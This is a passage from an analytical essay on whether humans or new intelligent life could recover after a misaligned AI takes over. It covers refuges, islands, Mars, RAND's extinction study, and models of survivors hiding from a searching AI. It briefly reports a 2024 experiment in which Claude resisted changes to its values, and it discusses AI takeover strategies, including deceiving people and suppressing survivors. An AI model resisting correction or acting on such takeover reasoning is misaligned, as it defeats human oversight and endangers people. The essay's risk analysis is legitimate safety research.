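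This evidence is almost entirely theoretical. Electronic computers are less than a century old, and none has run an industry unattended for even a year. The figure of millions of years also depends on someone or something continuing to make new hardware, because error correction can preserve stored information but can't supply the chips an AI needs to run.

### What could end an AI's control?

Error correction can protect an AI's file from accidental changes, but learning also changes the file, and could change the AI's goals. If its goals were in a separate part of the program, the AI could freeze that part and let the rest change. Nobody knows how to do this in a present-day neural network, where whatever goals the system has are mixed up with everything else it has learned. The AI could avoid learning, but it might then meet a problem it could not solve. Or it could build cleverer successors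 and use an old copy of itself to check them, but if the old copy could not understand what they were doing, the AI would have its own alignment problem.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that an AI's goals might shift as it improves itself. But they expect it to keep its goals by default, for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude resisted changes to its values. One experiment on a language model is weak evidence about what would happen over ten thousand years. Even if the goals did drift, people might not benefit. An AI that came to want staples instead of paperclips would have the same reasons to stop people from rebuilding. Drift would help survivors only if the AI came to value their freedom or stopped caring about anything they could threaten.

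War between AI systems could end one AI's rule sooner. Growiec and Prettner think a single system would probably come to dominate, because software can copy itself onto all the available hardware and small advantages would grow. Copies of the same AI might also cooperate better than human allies do if they share a goal such as making more paperclips, but they would be rivals if each wanted the largest possible number in its own reward counter. A war might destroy the chip factories that all the AIs depended on and give human survivors a chance to regain control, but it might also kill those survivors. Growiec and Prettner expect people to do badly even if several AIs remained in balance.

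An AI might also cause its own failure. Growiec and Prettner mention "wireheading", in which a system changes itself to receive unlimited reward without doing what it was supposed to do. Or an AI might expect the future to be so bad, by its own standards, that it would switch itself off. Wireheading might not free anyone, though, since the AI could still have reason to defend the computer that held its reward. A faulty update could be more dangerous to the AI, because identical copies share the same flaws and one mistake could disable all five sites at once.

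Natural disasters look like a weaker threat to an established AI. Machines would not need the harvests that a dust cloud could ruin, though the cloud would dim their solar panels. Cotra says a self-sufficient AI would have to prepare for geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids, and for heat and pollution from its own industry. MacAskill thinks an advanced civilization could predict and manage almost any environmental risk. A young AI with one working chip factory would be much easier to destroy than an old one with factories on several continents or in space.

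In the recovery model, the AI's failure rate should therefore start high and fall steeply once the AI can replace its own chips and robots. A single average lifetime would hide that fall. If an AI were equally likely to last 20 years or a million years, its average lifetime would be about 500,000 years, but survivors would still have a 50% chance of outlasting it within a generation.

### If the AI stopped working

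If a misaligned AI failed, people would be rid of their opponent, but they might also lose whatever was keeping them alive. The economists Growiec and Prettner consider a fully automated world in which people depend on an AI for survival and the AI then stops working. By that point it has replaced human-built machines with robotic factories that only it can operate, and its technology has become too complicated for anyone to understand. People have to rebuild with their own hands and brains, and they might fall back to a primitive state amid violent conflict. The economists say only that this "may or may not be an existential threat", depending on the state of the world at the time.

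The chance of recovery would depend heavily on when the AI failed. Growiec and Prettner treat an AI that fails at the moment it takes control as if no takeover had happened. If it failed after five years, most engineers and farmers would remember their work, and many old machines would still be in place. After 200 years, nobody alive would have run a power station, and perhaps nobody would have grown food.

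If the machines stopped, people whom the AI had looked after well could be in the most immediate danger. Suppose 8 billion people lived on food from automated farms. On Rodriguez's estimate, they would use up their stored supplies within a year, and none of them would be subsistence farmers. If 99.9 per cent of them died, the remaining 8 million would be far more than the species needs to continue, unless they were all in sealed shelters whose air and water also depended on the AI.

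If the AI disappeared, farmers whom it had only prevented from industrializing could still feed themselves, and their numbers would not collapse. But they might take centuries to discover that nobody was enforcing the ban on industry any more. They would also have no experience of industry, and after many generations they might not know that it was possible, so they would lack one of the main advantages that survivors of a nuclear war would have.

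Both groups would inherit the AI's machines, mostly as scrap. Refined metal, cable and solar panels would be useful even to people who could not repair a robotic factory. Stored copies of the AI would be more of a problem. An AI with backups in many places might have stopped running in only some of them, or it might have left machines that would restart it after a long silence. People who relearned how to generate electricity and connected an old data centre could switch the AI back on without knowing what it was.

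## Could refuges or stored knowledge bring humanity back?

People have proposed many refuges and backups to help the survivors of a global catastrophe start again, and have built a few. Refuges would keep a group of people alive in a bunker, on an island or on another planet. Backups would preserve seeds, genetic material, books or data for a later civilization. Most of the designers were planning for asteroids, nuclear wars and pandemics, so they assumed that the world outside would eventually become safe again.

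### Underground refuges

Complex systems can fail for reasons nobody foresaw, so engineers add barriers that work whatever the cause, such as lifeboats on a ship. The philosopher Karim Jebari applied this idea to humanity in *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy* (2015), which proposes underground refuges, each with about 150 people living in it at all times. The residents would already be inside when a catastrophe began, so nobody fleeing it could carry in a slow-acting disease. A government would draft them at random, as courts draft jurors, and replace them about once a year with people who had spent several weeks in quarantine. A small nuclear reactor that could run for 30 years without new fuel would power indoor farms. Each refuge would also hold manuals, scientific databases and equipment for restarting industry.

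Jebari gets a rough idea of a refuge's cost from the American Ohio-class submarine, which has a reactor and a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. He argues that even at ten times that price, a refuge would cost far less than a base on the Moon.

This design suits a hazard that fades within a few decades. *The bunker fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that only a planetary catastrophe could test a bunker properly. Smaller trials can still reveal a lot. The crew who lived in a sealed dome for the Biosphere 2 experiment were short of food, saw the oxygen level fall and split into factions. Jebari expects the yearly crews to expose problems like these before anyone's life depends on the refuge.

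If an AI searched for survivors, a refuge would have to stay hidden from it. Jebari wants the location to be a state secret, mainly to keep out desperate or infected people. But ten years of yearly crews would produce 1,500 former residents, besides the builders and officials, and an AI that had taken over the government could read its files. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, point out that an isolated refuge would overheat unless it released its waste heat to the surface, the surrounding rock, groundwater or a glacier. They treat this as an engineering problem, but the heat would also be a sign of people to an AI looking for them.

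Jebari suggests refuge doors that lock automatically at some sign of a global catastrophe, such as a stock-market crash. A gradual AI takeover might never trigger the locks, since share prices could rise throughout.

Beckstead (2014), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, doubts that refuges would add much even against ordinary hazards. He describes building one as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they can then help civilization recover when people outside could not do so without them. Some places and groups already serve as partial refuges without being intended to. Switzerland reportedly has enough communal shelters for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. Nuclear submarines carry crews of more than 100 and can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted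 peoples need no modern technology.

After a famine or a social collapse, a refuge would hold only a tiny share of the world's remaining food, tools and farmers. Beckstead thinks it would help most by keeping one well-supplied group isolated and working together while other survivors were scattered or fighting. Its residents might also be more likely than an uncontacted people to rebuild industry, if industry depends on a scientific culture that rarely arises.

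He classes runaway AI with alien invasion as an "overkill" catastrophe, in which a powerful hostile force could easily destroy any survivors. He gives this one sentence and no separate argument, and the claim holds only if the AI is both able to find a refuge and willing to look for it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are slightly more hopeful. They say Jebari's refuges might make humanity more resilient to agency risks as well as to disease, but they don't say how the residents would avoid an agent that had anticipated the plan.

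### Islands

American Samoa and New Caledonia imposed strict quarantines in 1918 and had no deaths from that year's influenza, according to Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*. In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) looked for whole countries that could protect themselves this way. Their later study, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, combines 14 indicators into a score from 0 to 1. Australia ranks first (0.71), followed by New Zealand (0.64) and Iceland (0.58). A good score would not help a country that closed its borders too late, and Boyd and Wilson note that researchers have hardly examined how quickly each country could close them.

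A country of that size could save an industrial society as well as lives. Turchin and Green think New Zealand could keep its technology at about a mid-twentieth-century level, without an advanced computer industry, and that its people might resettle the Earth within several centuries. That may be optimistic, because New Zealand's energy supply is precarious and it cannot make some essential components, so a long break in trade could cause New Zealand to collapse too.

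*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) draws on 152 documents about seven kinds of hazard, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks and pandemics. It finds that no place on Earth is resilient to all seven. Australia did best, but even it would need continued trade and cooperation with other countries. The paper did not review AI takeover, and some of the advantages it identifies would count for much less against a hostile AI. An effective government and a large industrial base would help a country through a volcanic winter, but they would also make it one of the first places that an AI needed to control.

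Smaller and poorer islands would attract less attention. Turchin and Green favour the Kerguelen Islands, a French territory in the southern Indian Ocean with about 45 inhabitants, 3,000 sheep and no airport. The nearest permanent settlement is about 3,000 kilometres away. Survivors could live there for a very long time, but the islands have no large trees. Without stored timber or seedlings, the survivors' descendants might never build a ship to leave.

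During the Second World War, Germany used isolated islands as secret bases, and the Allies sent cruisers even to remote Kerguelen to look for Germans. Turchin and Green think that a hostile AI might not bother to hunt down small, remote groups that posed no immediate risk to its interests. They add that its calculation could change. An island that was not worth searching in the first year might be worth searching a century later, when the AI had more machines and fewer urgent uses for them.

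### The Moon and Mars

A settlement on another planet could survive disasters that no bunker could, such as a toxin that spread through the whole atmosphere. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, has suggested a self-sustaining settlement on Mars as a "backup drive" for humanity, but nobody lives there yet. Turchin and Green suggest practising on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic, where researchers already run a simulated Mars base, since people who could not sustain themselves there would certainly fail on Mars.

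Jebari roughly estimated the cost of a Moon colony from an optimistic figure of $35 billion for a four-person base. At twenty times that size, a colony of 80 people would cost about $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year to run. This leaves out the industry the colony would need to do without supplies from Earth. Low gravity might also harm children who grew up there. Baum and colleagues think refuges could be much cheaper if they were added to missions that governments and companies would fly anyway. It is hard to say how much safety this spending would provide because, as Nick D and Rob S (2019) note in *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, there is very little historical data for estimating such risks.

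Distance would protect settlers on Mars from a disaster confined to Earth, but an AI could spread beyond Earth. Everyone would know where the settlement was, and its air, water and power would depend on computers that a radio signal from Earth could reach in less than half an hour. Turchin and Green note that even a starship could not outrun a dangerous AI. An AI that set out to use the matter and energy of the solar system would eventually reach Mars, even if it had no interest in the people there. A settlement could outlast an AI that failed before it could leave Earth, but only if the settlers could make every spare part themselves, which no one has yet managed even in the Arctic.

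### The RAND study

The most detailed study of whether an AI could kill everyone is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND published in May 2025. Isolated people are central to it. The researchers' hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. They also set aside catastrophes with survivors, including the collapse of society.

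They examined three methods.

| Scenario | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | They found no plausible way for an AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | They could not tell whether this is a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out |
| Malicious geoengineering | Gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable, though it is unclear what AI would contribute |

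The researchers acknowledge that the third result could falsify the hypothesis. But they think none of the three could cause extinction unless someone intended it, and even then the attacker would face severe obstacles.

Vermeer writes that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these methods. It would have to aim for human extinction and control the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical factories. It would also have to be able to persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and did not notice its plan, and to keep operating without human maintainers. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

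The last requirement matters because a pandemic would miss isolated communities. The AI would have to reach them while the people who ran its power stations were dying. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers' judgement that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Isolated communities are therefore the chief obstacle to extinction in this scenario, because the AI would have to keep operating without its human workforce to reach them. But the researchers add that an attacker might combine several methods, so that no single one had to reach everyone. They also note that a population large enough to survive could still be so weak that the next natural disaster wiped it out.

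The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied that an AI would not have to kill everyone to win. Conquerors seldom kill the whole population. In 1940 a German bombing raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The Observatory argued that once an AI had gained control in a similar way, it could cause extinction by any means and over any timespan, if it wanted to. The Observatory also saw no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods RAND had studied.

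RAND's work gives good reason to think that some people would survive a single attack by an AI that did not yet rule the world. The reply shows why this is little comfort if the AI does rule it. Suppose 100 communities are still isolated and each has a 1 per cent chance of being found every year. About 37 would remain hidden after a century and probably none after a thousand years, so their isolation, the chief obstacle to the AI, would only delay it.

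But "any timespan" holds only if the AI lasts, and given RAND's fourth requirement, it might not. In the Dutch example, the occupation ended after five years because outside armies defeated Germany. An AI that ruled the whole world would have no such outside enemy, though it could still break down.

The two sides were arguing only about extinction, and an AI could leave every isolated community alone and still prevent recovery.

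### Hiding and rebuilding

A group may be safest from a surviving AI while it is small, poor and quiet. To recover, it has to grow, use more energy and communicate with other groups, and each of these makes it easier to notice.

A rough model shows how quickly the danger could increase. Suppose that the chance of the AI noticing a group in any year is its population multiplied by a constant *k*. If the group grows steadily at rate *g* from *N*₀ people to *N*₁, then

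chance of staying unnoticed = *e*^(−*k*(*N*₁ − *N*₀)/*g*)

As a made-up example, suppose a group of 1,000 people has a one-in-10,000 chance of being noticed each year and doubles in size every 50 years. Then *k*, the yearly chance per person, is one in 10 million.

| Population reached | Years of growth | Chance of staying unnoticed | Chance if the group had stayed at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 166 | 94% | 98% |
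| 100,000 | 332 | 49% | 97% |
| 1 million | 498 | 0.07% | 95% |

Half of the exposure comes in the last doubling, from 500,000 people to a million. Growing faster helps, because the group spends less time at each size, but a group that doubled every 25 years would still have only a 3 per cent chance of reaching a million unnoticed. The model understates the danger in one respect, because it leaves out the extra energy each person uses as the group industrializes. It could also overstate the danger. An AI might ignore farmers and react only to electricity, in which case a group could grow to a million safely. But the group could not know where the limit was until it had crossed it.

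Splitting into separate villages would help survivors hide, because an AI that found one village of 1,000 would not necessarily learn of the others. But isolated villages of that size could not support engineers, and once they began to trade, the AI could follow the roads from one village to the rest.

The longer a small population hides, the more of its crafts it tends to lose, so a village that avoided attention for three centuries might emerge with less skill than it had at the start. Its people would also have to decide when to come out. After a nuclear winter, they could measure the sunlight to tell whether conditions had improved, but after an AI takeover, a long silence might mean that the AI had failed, that it had not noticed them, or that it had noticed them and saw no need to act. They might be able to find out only by starting to rebuild.

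The equipment in a refuge raises the same difficulty. Jebari's residents would come out with solar cells, databases and small manufacturing plants. They would be some of the people best able to rebuild, so an AI would have more reason to stop them than to stop a village of shepherds. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, would instead put real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers in a refuge, with the tools they use. He was thinking of what 100 people could maintain, not of AI, but his refuge would look much less threatening to one. It would also take far longer to produce a civilization. Jason Matheny, another researcher Beckstead quotes, thought that 100 people would take thousands of years to repopulate the Earth.

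In the online discussion *Is it time to talk about AI doomsday prepping yet*, one participant expects an AI to stop looking for people once the search is no longer worth the resources. A few people might then survive, with stone-age technology at best, but they would be safe only while they stayed that weak.

### Seeds, books and data

Stored seeds and books avoid part of this problem because they don't need food or light fires. The best-known backup, the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, keeps duplicates of the world's crop seeds inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island. *Assessing the tolerance to room temperature and viability of freeze-dried mice spermatozoa* notes that the vault stays cold enough to work without electricity. After the war in Syria cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew their duplicates from Svalbard in 2015 and grew new stocks in Lebanon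 and Morocco.

Animals are harder to store. According to *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation*, the Frozen Zoo in San Diego holds more than 10,000 samples of living cells, eggs, sperm and embryos from nearly 1,000 kinds of animal, with duplicates at several sites. Collections like this need a constant supply of liquid nitrogen and would spoil soon after deliveries stopped. Researchers have freeze-dried mouse sperm in search of a storage method that works at room temperature. They had earlier suggested keeping samples in cold natural tunnels under the Moon's surface, but they say this is very expensive and unrealistic with current technology.

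Other archives hold information. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of public computer code on film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. In 2019 an Israeli spacecraft carrying a "lunar library" of about 30 million pages on thin nickel discs crashed on the Moon, though the discs may have survived. Turchin and Green prefer to keep books, seeds and data on the islands where people are most likely to survive, which would cost little and put the archive near the survivors.

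An archive is useful only if someone can read it and has a use for it. The Syrian collection recovered because trained botanists were alive, knew where the duplicates were and had land to plant them on. Hanson expects that a very small group would learn little of practical value from books and that its machines would soon break down. The code stored under Svalbard is useless to people without computers. Only a society that could fly to the Moon could reach the lunar library, and that society would already have recovered.

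Backups have further weaknesses against a surviving AI. Many are in well-known locations, because people who deposit seeds need to be able to get them back. Keeping copies in several places protects a collection from a fire or a local war, but not from an AI that knows where the copies are. The AI would also have its own copies of most of what people have written, so it would know what the survivors were likely to try next. It might still leave the backups alone, or even take care of them, because the genetic material of thousands of species could be useful in its research.

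Stored knowledge could matter most after an AI had failed. People who had spent centuries under a ban on industry could learn from an archive that industry was possible. The archive would have to last thousands of years without power and be understandable to people who no longer spoke any present-day language. Pictures of a water wheel driving a generator would help them more than code. A careful archivist might also leave out working copies of AI systems, so that readers did not restart the one that had ruled their ancestors.

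### When refuges would still help

In the recovery model, survivors who hide without rebuilding can recover only if the AI fails before they die out. Suppose that they die out at a rate of 0.2 per century, as the hunted survivors did, and that refuges halve this rate. As before, unopposed survivors have a 98 per cent chance of recovering.

| Average life of the AI | Chance of recovery without refuges | Chance of recovery with refuges |
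|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 89% | 93% |
| 500 years | 49% | 65% |
| 10,000 years | 5% | 9% |

Refuges help most when the AI lasts about as long as the survivors would. If it fails within decades, most groups outlast it anyway, and if it lasts for ten thousand years, few do even with refuges. The top row probably understates what refuges could do, because a violent takeover might kill people much faster in its first few years than the constant rate implies.

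A refuge's supplies would have to last as long as the AI did. An AI that killed its human workforce too early could lose most of its computing power within 20 years, as its chips wore out. A submarine's crew would run out of food within a few months, and people in a Swiss shelter not long afterwards. Some private American shelters can support people for up to five years. Jebari's refuge, with its indoor farms and 30-year reactor, is the only one of these that might keep people alive until the machines stopped.

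A less capable system could be even easier to outlast. Turchin and Green imagine a large army of military drones that begins to attack people indiscriminately because of a wrong command or a computer virus. People on a remote island might survive unnoticed until the drones ran out of fuel, batteries and ammunition. The drones would not repair themselves or revise their plans, so the danger would pass. Participants in the prepping discussion also thought survivors were more likely after an accident with a narrow AI than after a takeover by a general one.

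Bunkers could also protect people from one another. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) report in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* that in 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was telling his staff they would need a bunker once the company created AGI. He seems to have worried that governments would want the technology badly enough to threaten the scientists who built it. A bunker might well help protect the scientists from governments, but it would do little to protect them from the AGI.

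People might also stop a takeover partway, perhaps by shutting down the data centres and power grids the AI was running on. They could then face hunger, disease and ruined industry without an opponent, and refuges, islands and seed vaults would work as intended. If a refuge had never connected its computers to an outside network, they would be among the few machines people could trust while checking whether copies of the AI were still running elsewhere.

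## Could intelligent life evolve again on Earth?

If a catastrophe killed all humans but left other animals alive, their descendants could eventually build a civilization. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022), a paper about searching for signs of alien technology, describes this as plausible because intelligence, tool use, communication and social behaviour are all common among animals. The chance would depend heavily on what killed people and what else died with them. It would also depend on how long Earth remains habitable, since evolution might need hundreds of millions of years.

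### How long complex life has left

The Sun is slowly brightening, which will eventually make Earth too hot for plants. But they might run out of carbon dioxide first, because rainwater reacts faster with rock in a warmer climate, and the reaction removes carbon dioxide from the air. Plants need carbon dioxide to grow, and land animals need plants. In 1982 two scientists estimated that land plants had only another 100 million years. Most later estimates have been close to a billion.

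*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) raises the figure to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years. Recent data suggest that warming speeds up the reaction with rock less than earlier modellers assumed, so more carbon dioxide would stay in the air. Plants such as maize can also live on less of it. On these assumptions, plants survive until the heat kills them. Graham and colleagues put the limit at 65 °C because one grass, helped by a virus-infected fungus, stays healthy through weeks of daily exposure to that temperature.

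Later studies broadly agree, though not all are independent. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) adds sea-floor reactions to the same model. These reactions could shorten the time left, but more than a billion years remains likely. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a more detailed, three-dimensional climate model and estimates 1.35 to 1.87 billion years.

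A species that builds machines also needs oxygen, which could run out sooner. In *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, Ozaki and Reinhard (2021) simulated Earth's chemistry from 600 million years ago to the present about 400,000 times, using different settings. They took 4,787 runs that ended with conditions like today's and continued them into the future. On average, oxygen fell below 1 per cent of its present level after 1.08 billion years, give or take 140 million.

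Fire would probably become impossible before most of the oxygen disappears. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an open fire needs about 88 per cent of today's oxygen, while people need at least 53 to 59 per cent, judging by the highest settlements. A species that had to smelt metal might therefore have somewhat less than a billion years. It might have more if Graham and colleagues are right, because the oxygen loss that Ozaki and Reinhard predict results partly from plants running short of carbon dioxide. A billion years is a reasonable round figure.

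### Carter's argument

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence was probably very unlikely to evolve. People appeared when Earth was roughly 5 billion years old, about halfway through the Sun's stable lifetime. Carter saw no reason why intelligence should take about as long to evolve as a star takes to age. If it usually evolved much faster, people should have appeared when the Sun was young. If it usually took far longer, almost every planet would run out of time. Intelligence would probably arrive late on the few planets where it did evolve, as it did on Earth, and only those planets would have observers.

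Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps", each of them "against the odds within the allowed time", as he put it in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). If a step takes *w* years on average, and *w* is much longer than the available time *t*, the chance that it happens in time is about *t*/*w*. If *n* such steps must happen in order, the chance that all of them are complete by time *t* rises in proportion to *tⁿ*. When they do all happen, the last one therefore tends to come late, on average after a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period. Rearranging this gives

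number of hard steps ≈ time taken / time left

Earth has had liquid water for about 4.4 billion years. The formula gives four or five hard steps if Earth has 1 billion habitable years left, and two or three if it has 1.86 billion. Carter first estimated one or two, because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun was stable. He later raised his estimate to five or six.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) take a fixed set of four steps, the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence, and estimate how long each one takes. They start by assuming very little, treating every order of magnitude for the average wait as equally likely, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10 billion billion years. They then update on the dates in the fossil record,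 allowing for the fact that nobody could have observed intelligence failing to evolve on Earth. With all four steps included, they put more than 99 per cent of the probability on waits so long that intelligence had less than a 1 per cent chance of evolving on Earth in time.

Much of this pessimism comes from the starting assumption about how long the steps could take. The fossil dates are strong evidence against very short waits but barely distinguish a wait of 100 billion years from one of a trillion, so the longest waits remain plausible if we considered them plausible at the start. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that, in a three-step version, we would have to rule out average waits of more than 40 billion years before looking at any fossils to give even 10 per cent probability to intelligence having had a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving. They think that would be unreasonable,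 given how little anyone knows about how these steps happened.

People could only have found themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, so their existence does not show that this was likely. Intelligence might not evolve on Earth a second time, and the probability that it would is unknown.

### Were the steps really unlikely?

Mills and colleagues propose an explanation without any hard steps. Researchers usually infer that a step is hard because it seems to have happened only once, but other examples may have died out without leaving a trace. Around 100 million years ago, an amoeba acquired photosynthetic machinery independently of the ancestors of plants. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species in this group. If such a group had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

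The first species to take an evolutionary step may also prevent others from taking it, by occupying the niche or changing the environment. For example, modern humans may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction.

This account also explains why people appeared so late. Oxygen did not settle near its present level until about 400 million years ago, so no human population could have lasted during the first 91 per cent of Earth's history, however fast evolution went. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. They suggest testing the two views by studying the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If none of the steps is hard, oxygen should be common in those atmospheres.

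Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which intelligence could evolve only after vertebrates reached land, which itself required oxygen to rise first. This made fast rates more likely, but there was still a more than 60 per cent probability that the rates were so slow that intelligence had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. That figure depends on the same very wide range of rates assumed at the start, so it does not settle the dispute. On present evidence, intelligence could be either a likely result of evolution on a planet like Earth or a very unlikely one.

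### What would have to evolve again

Evolution would rarely have to start from nothing. A disease that killed only people would leave apes and thousands of other mammal species alive, and one of them would only have to go from a clever animal to a technological one. In a scenario in *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021), this takes perhaps only a few million years. The paper mentions the astronomer Frank Drake's suggestion that raccoons might be next, since they are intelligent and adaptable and have very flexible hands.

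If mammals died out and birds survived, the descendants of crows might be clever enough to make complicated machines, but they would need something better than a beak to do it. Octopuses have arms that are very good at handling objects, but they live in water, where they cannot light a fire.

If only microbes survived, the chance of intelligent life evolving again would depend on which ones. Algae have complex cells, but their descendants would have to evolve into animals, reach the land and become intelligent. The first time, it took about 1.8 billion years to get from complex cells to people, which is close to the longest estimate of the time left. If only bacteria survived, complex cells would have to evolve again too. Evolution might go faster the second time if low oxygen caused much of the original delay. But land plants would also have to return for fire to be possible. They provide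 fuel, and Ozaki and Reinhard's simulations without them have somewhat less oxygen throughout, when even a small shortfall could prevent fire.

Convergent evolution, in which different lineages independently evolve similar traits, gives some reason for optimism. Eyes that form images have evolved perhaps 40 times. Crows and octopuses both use tools, although the last ancestor octopuses shared with mammals was presumably a tiny, unintelligent marine worm. Mills and colleagues add that anthropologists struggle to find any trait behind human technology that other animals lack entirely.

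Crows and octopuses evolved problem-solving separately, which shows that it evolves fairly easily. This doesn't show that technology does too, because neither has built up tools and knowledge over many generations as people have. Doing so may require language. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues discuss the theory that human language depends on the ability to combine words into ever larger structures, which might have needed a very lucky combination of genes. Apes are weaker evidence of convergence than crows, and Neanderthals are weaker still, because both inherited much of their intelligence from ancestors they shared with people.

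Apes might not produce another technological species within five or six million years, even though humans evolved in about that time after their lineage split from that of chimpanzees. The chimpanzee lineage had just as long and did not produce one.

The longer record is also evidence against a very short wait. Vertebrates have lived on land for about 340 million years, and mammals lived alongside the dinosaurs for some 150 million of those without developing technology. Suppose that a technological species could have appeared at any time in those 340 million years. The chance of waiting at least that long would be 0.1 per cent if the average wait were 50 million years, and 51 per cent if it were 500 million. The wait from now could be shorter than this suggests, since apes are much closer to technology than the first land vertebrates were.

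### The chance of a second civilization

Suppose that only one step remains and that it is equally likely to happen in any year, with an average wait of *w*. If Earth stays suitable for another *T* years, then

chance that intelligence evolves again = 1 − *e*^(−*T*/*w*)

If two steps remain, each with the same average wait, the chance falls to

1 − (1 + *T*/*w*) × *e*^(−*T*/*w*)

In the table, *T* is a billion years minus any time that a surviving AI controls the planet. This assumes that the AI prevents evolution from producing a rival but leaves the biosphere intact.

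| Average wait for each step | Time the AI holds the planet | Chance if one step remains | Chance if two steps remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million years | None | 86% | 59% |
| 500 million years | 800 million years | 33% | 6% |
| 5 billion years | None | 18% | 2% |
| 5 billion years | 800 million years | 4% | 0.08% |
| Any | 1 billion years or more | 0 | 0 |

Nobody knows *w*, even roughly. If it were equally likely to be 500 million or 5 billion years, the chance of intelligent life evolving again would be 52 per cent with one step left and no AI. Replacing the 5 billion years with a trillion would lower the chance to 43 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the step is fairly easy. The chance therefore depends mainly on how likely the remaining step is to be fairly easy.

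An AI that left the biosphere alone would have to last a very long time to make intelligent life much less likely to evolve again. If it failed after 10 million years, the chance in the first row would still be 86 per cent. Human survivors would probably have died out long before then, but evolution could resume. Some researchers think an AI could last for millions of years, or even trillions, so it might outlast Earth's habitable period. But a much shorter-lived AI could also prevent intelligent life from evolving again if it damaged the biosphere.

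### How an AI could prevent it by accident

AISafety.info's *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI* argues that many people's comforting thought about nuclear war, that nature would reclaim the cities, would not hold for a misaligned superintelligence, because the AI would still be there, using the sunlight and materials that living things need. It could prevent intelligent life from evolving again without intending to. Humans have not set out to stop other animals from becoming intelligent, yet nearly 90 per cent of plant growth on land is now under direct human influence.

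An AI whose industry covered the land or overheated the planet would stop intelligent life from evolving again, but lesser damage could also prevent it. Suppose the AI stripped the continents for a million years, then broke down and left only simple life behind. It would have used up only a thousandth of the time available. But if evolution then had three steps left instead of one, each with an average wait of 500 million years, the chance of intelligence evolving again would fall from 86 to 32 per cent.

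The AI might prevent technology from developing again even if it left most animals alive. If it lowered the oxygen in the air by 15 per cent, perhaps to slow the corrosion of its machines, apes could still breathe but open fires could not keep burning. The apes' descendants might become very intelligent, but without fire they might never smelt copper.

An AI that wanted to prevent rivals would have plenty of warning, because human ancestors made stone tools for more than two million years before anyone worked metal. The AI would already occupy the niche that a new technological species needed, so Mills and colleagues' explanation of why some evolutionary steps seem to have happened only once would then apply to it too.

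Intelligent life could still evolve again in some cases. An AI might kill everyone with a disease and then break down within decades because it could not make new chips, leaving forests and animals to recover. Less plausibly, it might move into space and leave Earth alone. AISafety.info also says that an AI could value nature for its own sake. Such an AI might protect animals for as long as it lasted, but this would help a new civilization emerge only if the AI also let the animals develop one.

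### Would a new species count as recovery?

If recovery means the return of a civilization that humans direct, a civilization of intelligent raccoons would not count, even if it went well. It might still make up for some of the loss from human extinction, depending on why extinction is bad.

One common view is that extinction is bad because it would prevent future happy lives. On this view, it does not matter which species lives them. Bostrom's and Greaves's accounts of existential catastrophe also allow for a successor species. But the new species might be crueller than people or less capable of happiness, and it could build a misaligned AI of its own. If its civilization were worth half as much as humanity's on average, an 18 per cent chance that it appears would offset 9 per cent of the loss.

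*Unfinished Business* develops a different idea, first proposed by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. If people died out soon, they would leave important work undone, which would be unfortunate apart from the lost happiness. A new species would mostly have its own work to do. It might take up some human projects, such as finding out how the universe began, and it could continue others if it found records of them, perhaps in the "lunar library" if its discs lasted that long. But it could not carry on a family, a religion or a nation, so for people who care most about those, humanity's extinction would be just as great a loss even if another intelligent species evolved.

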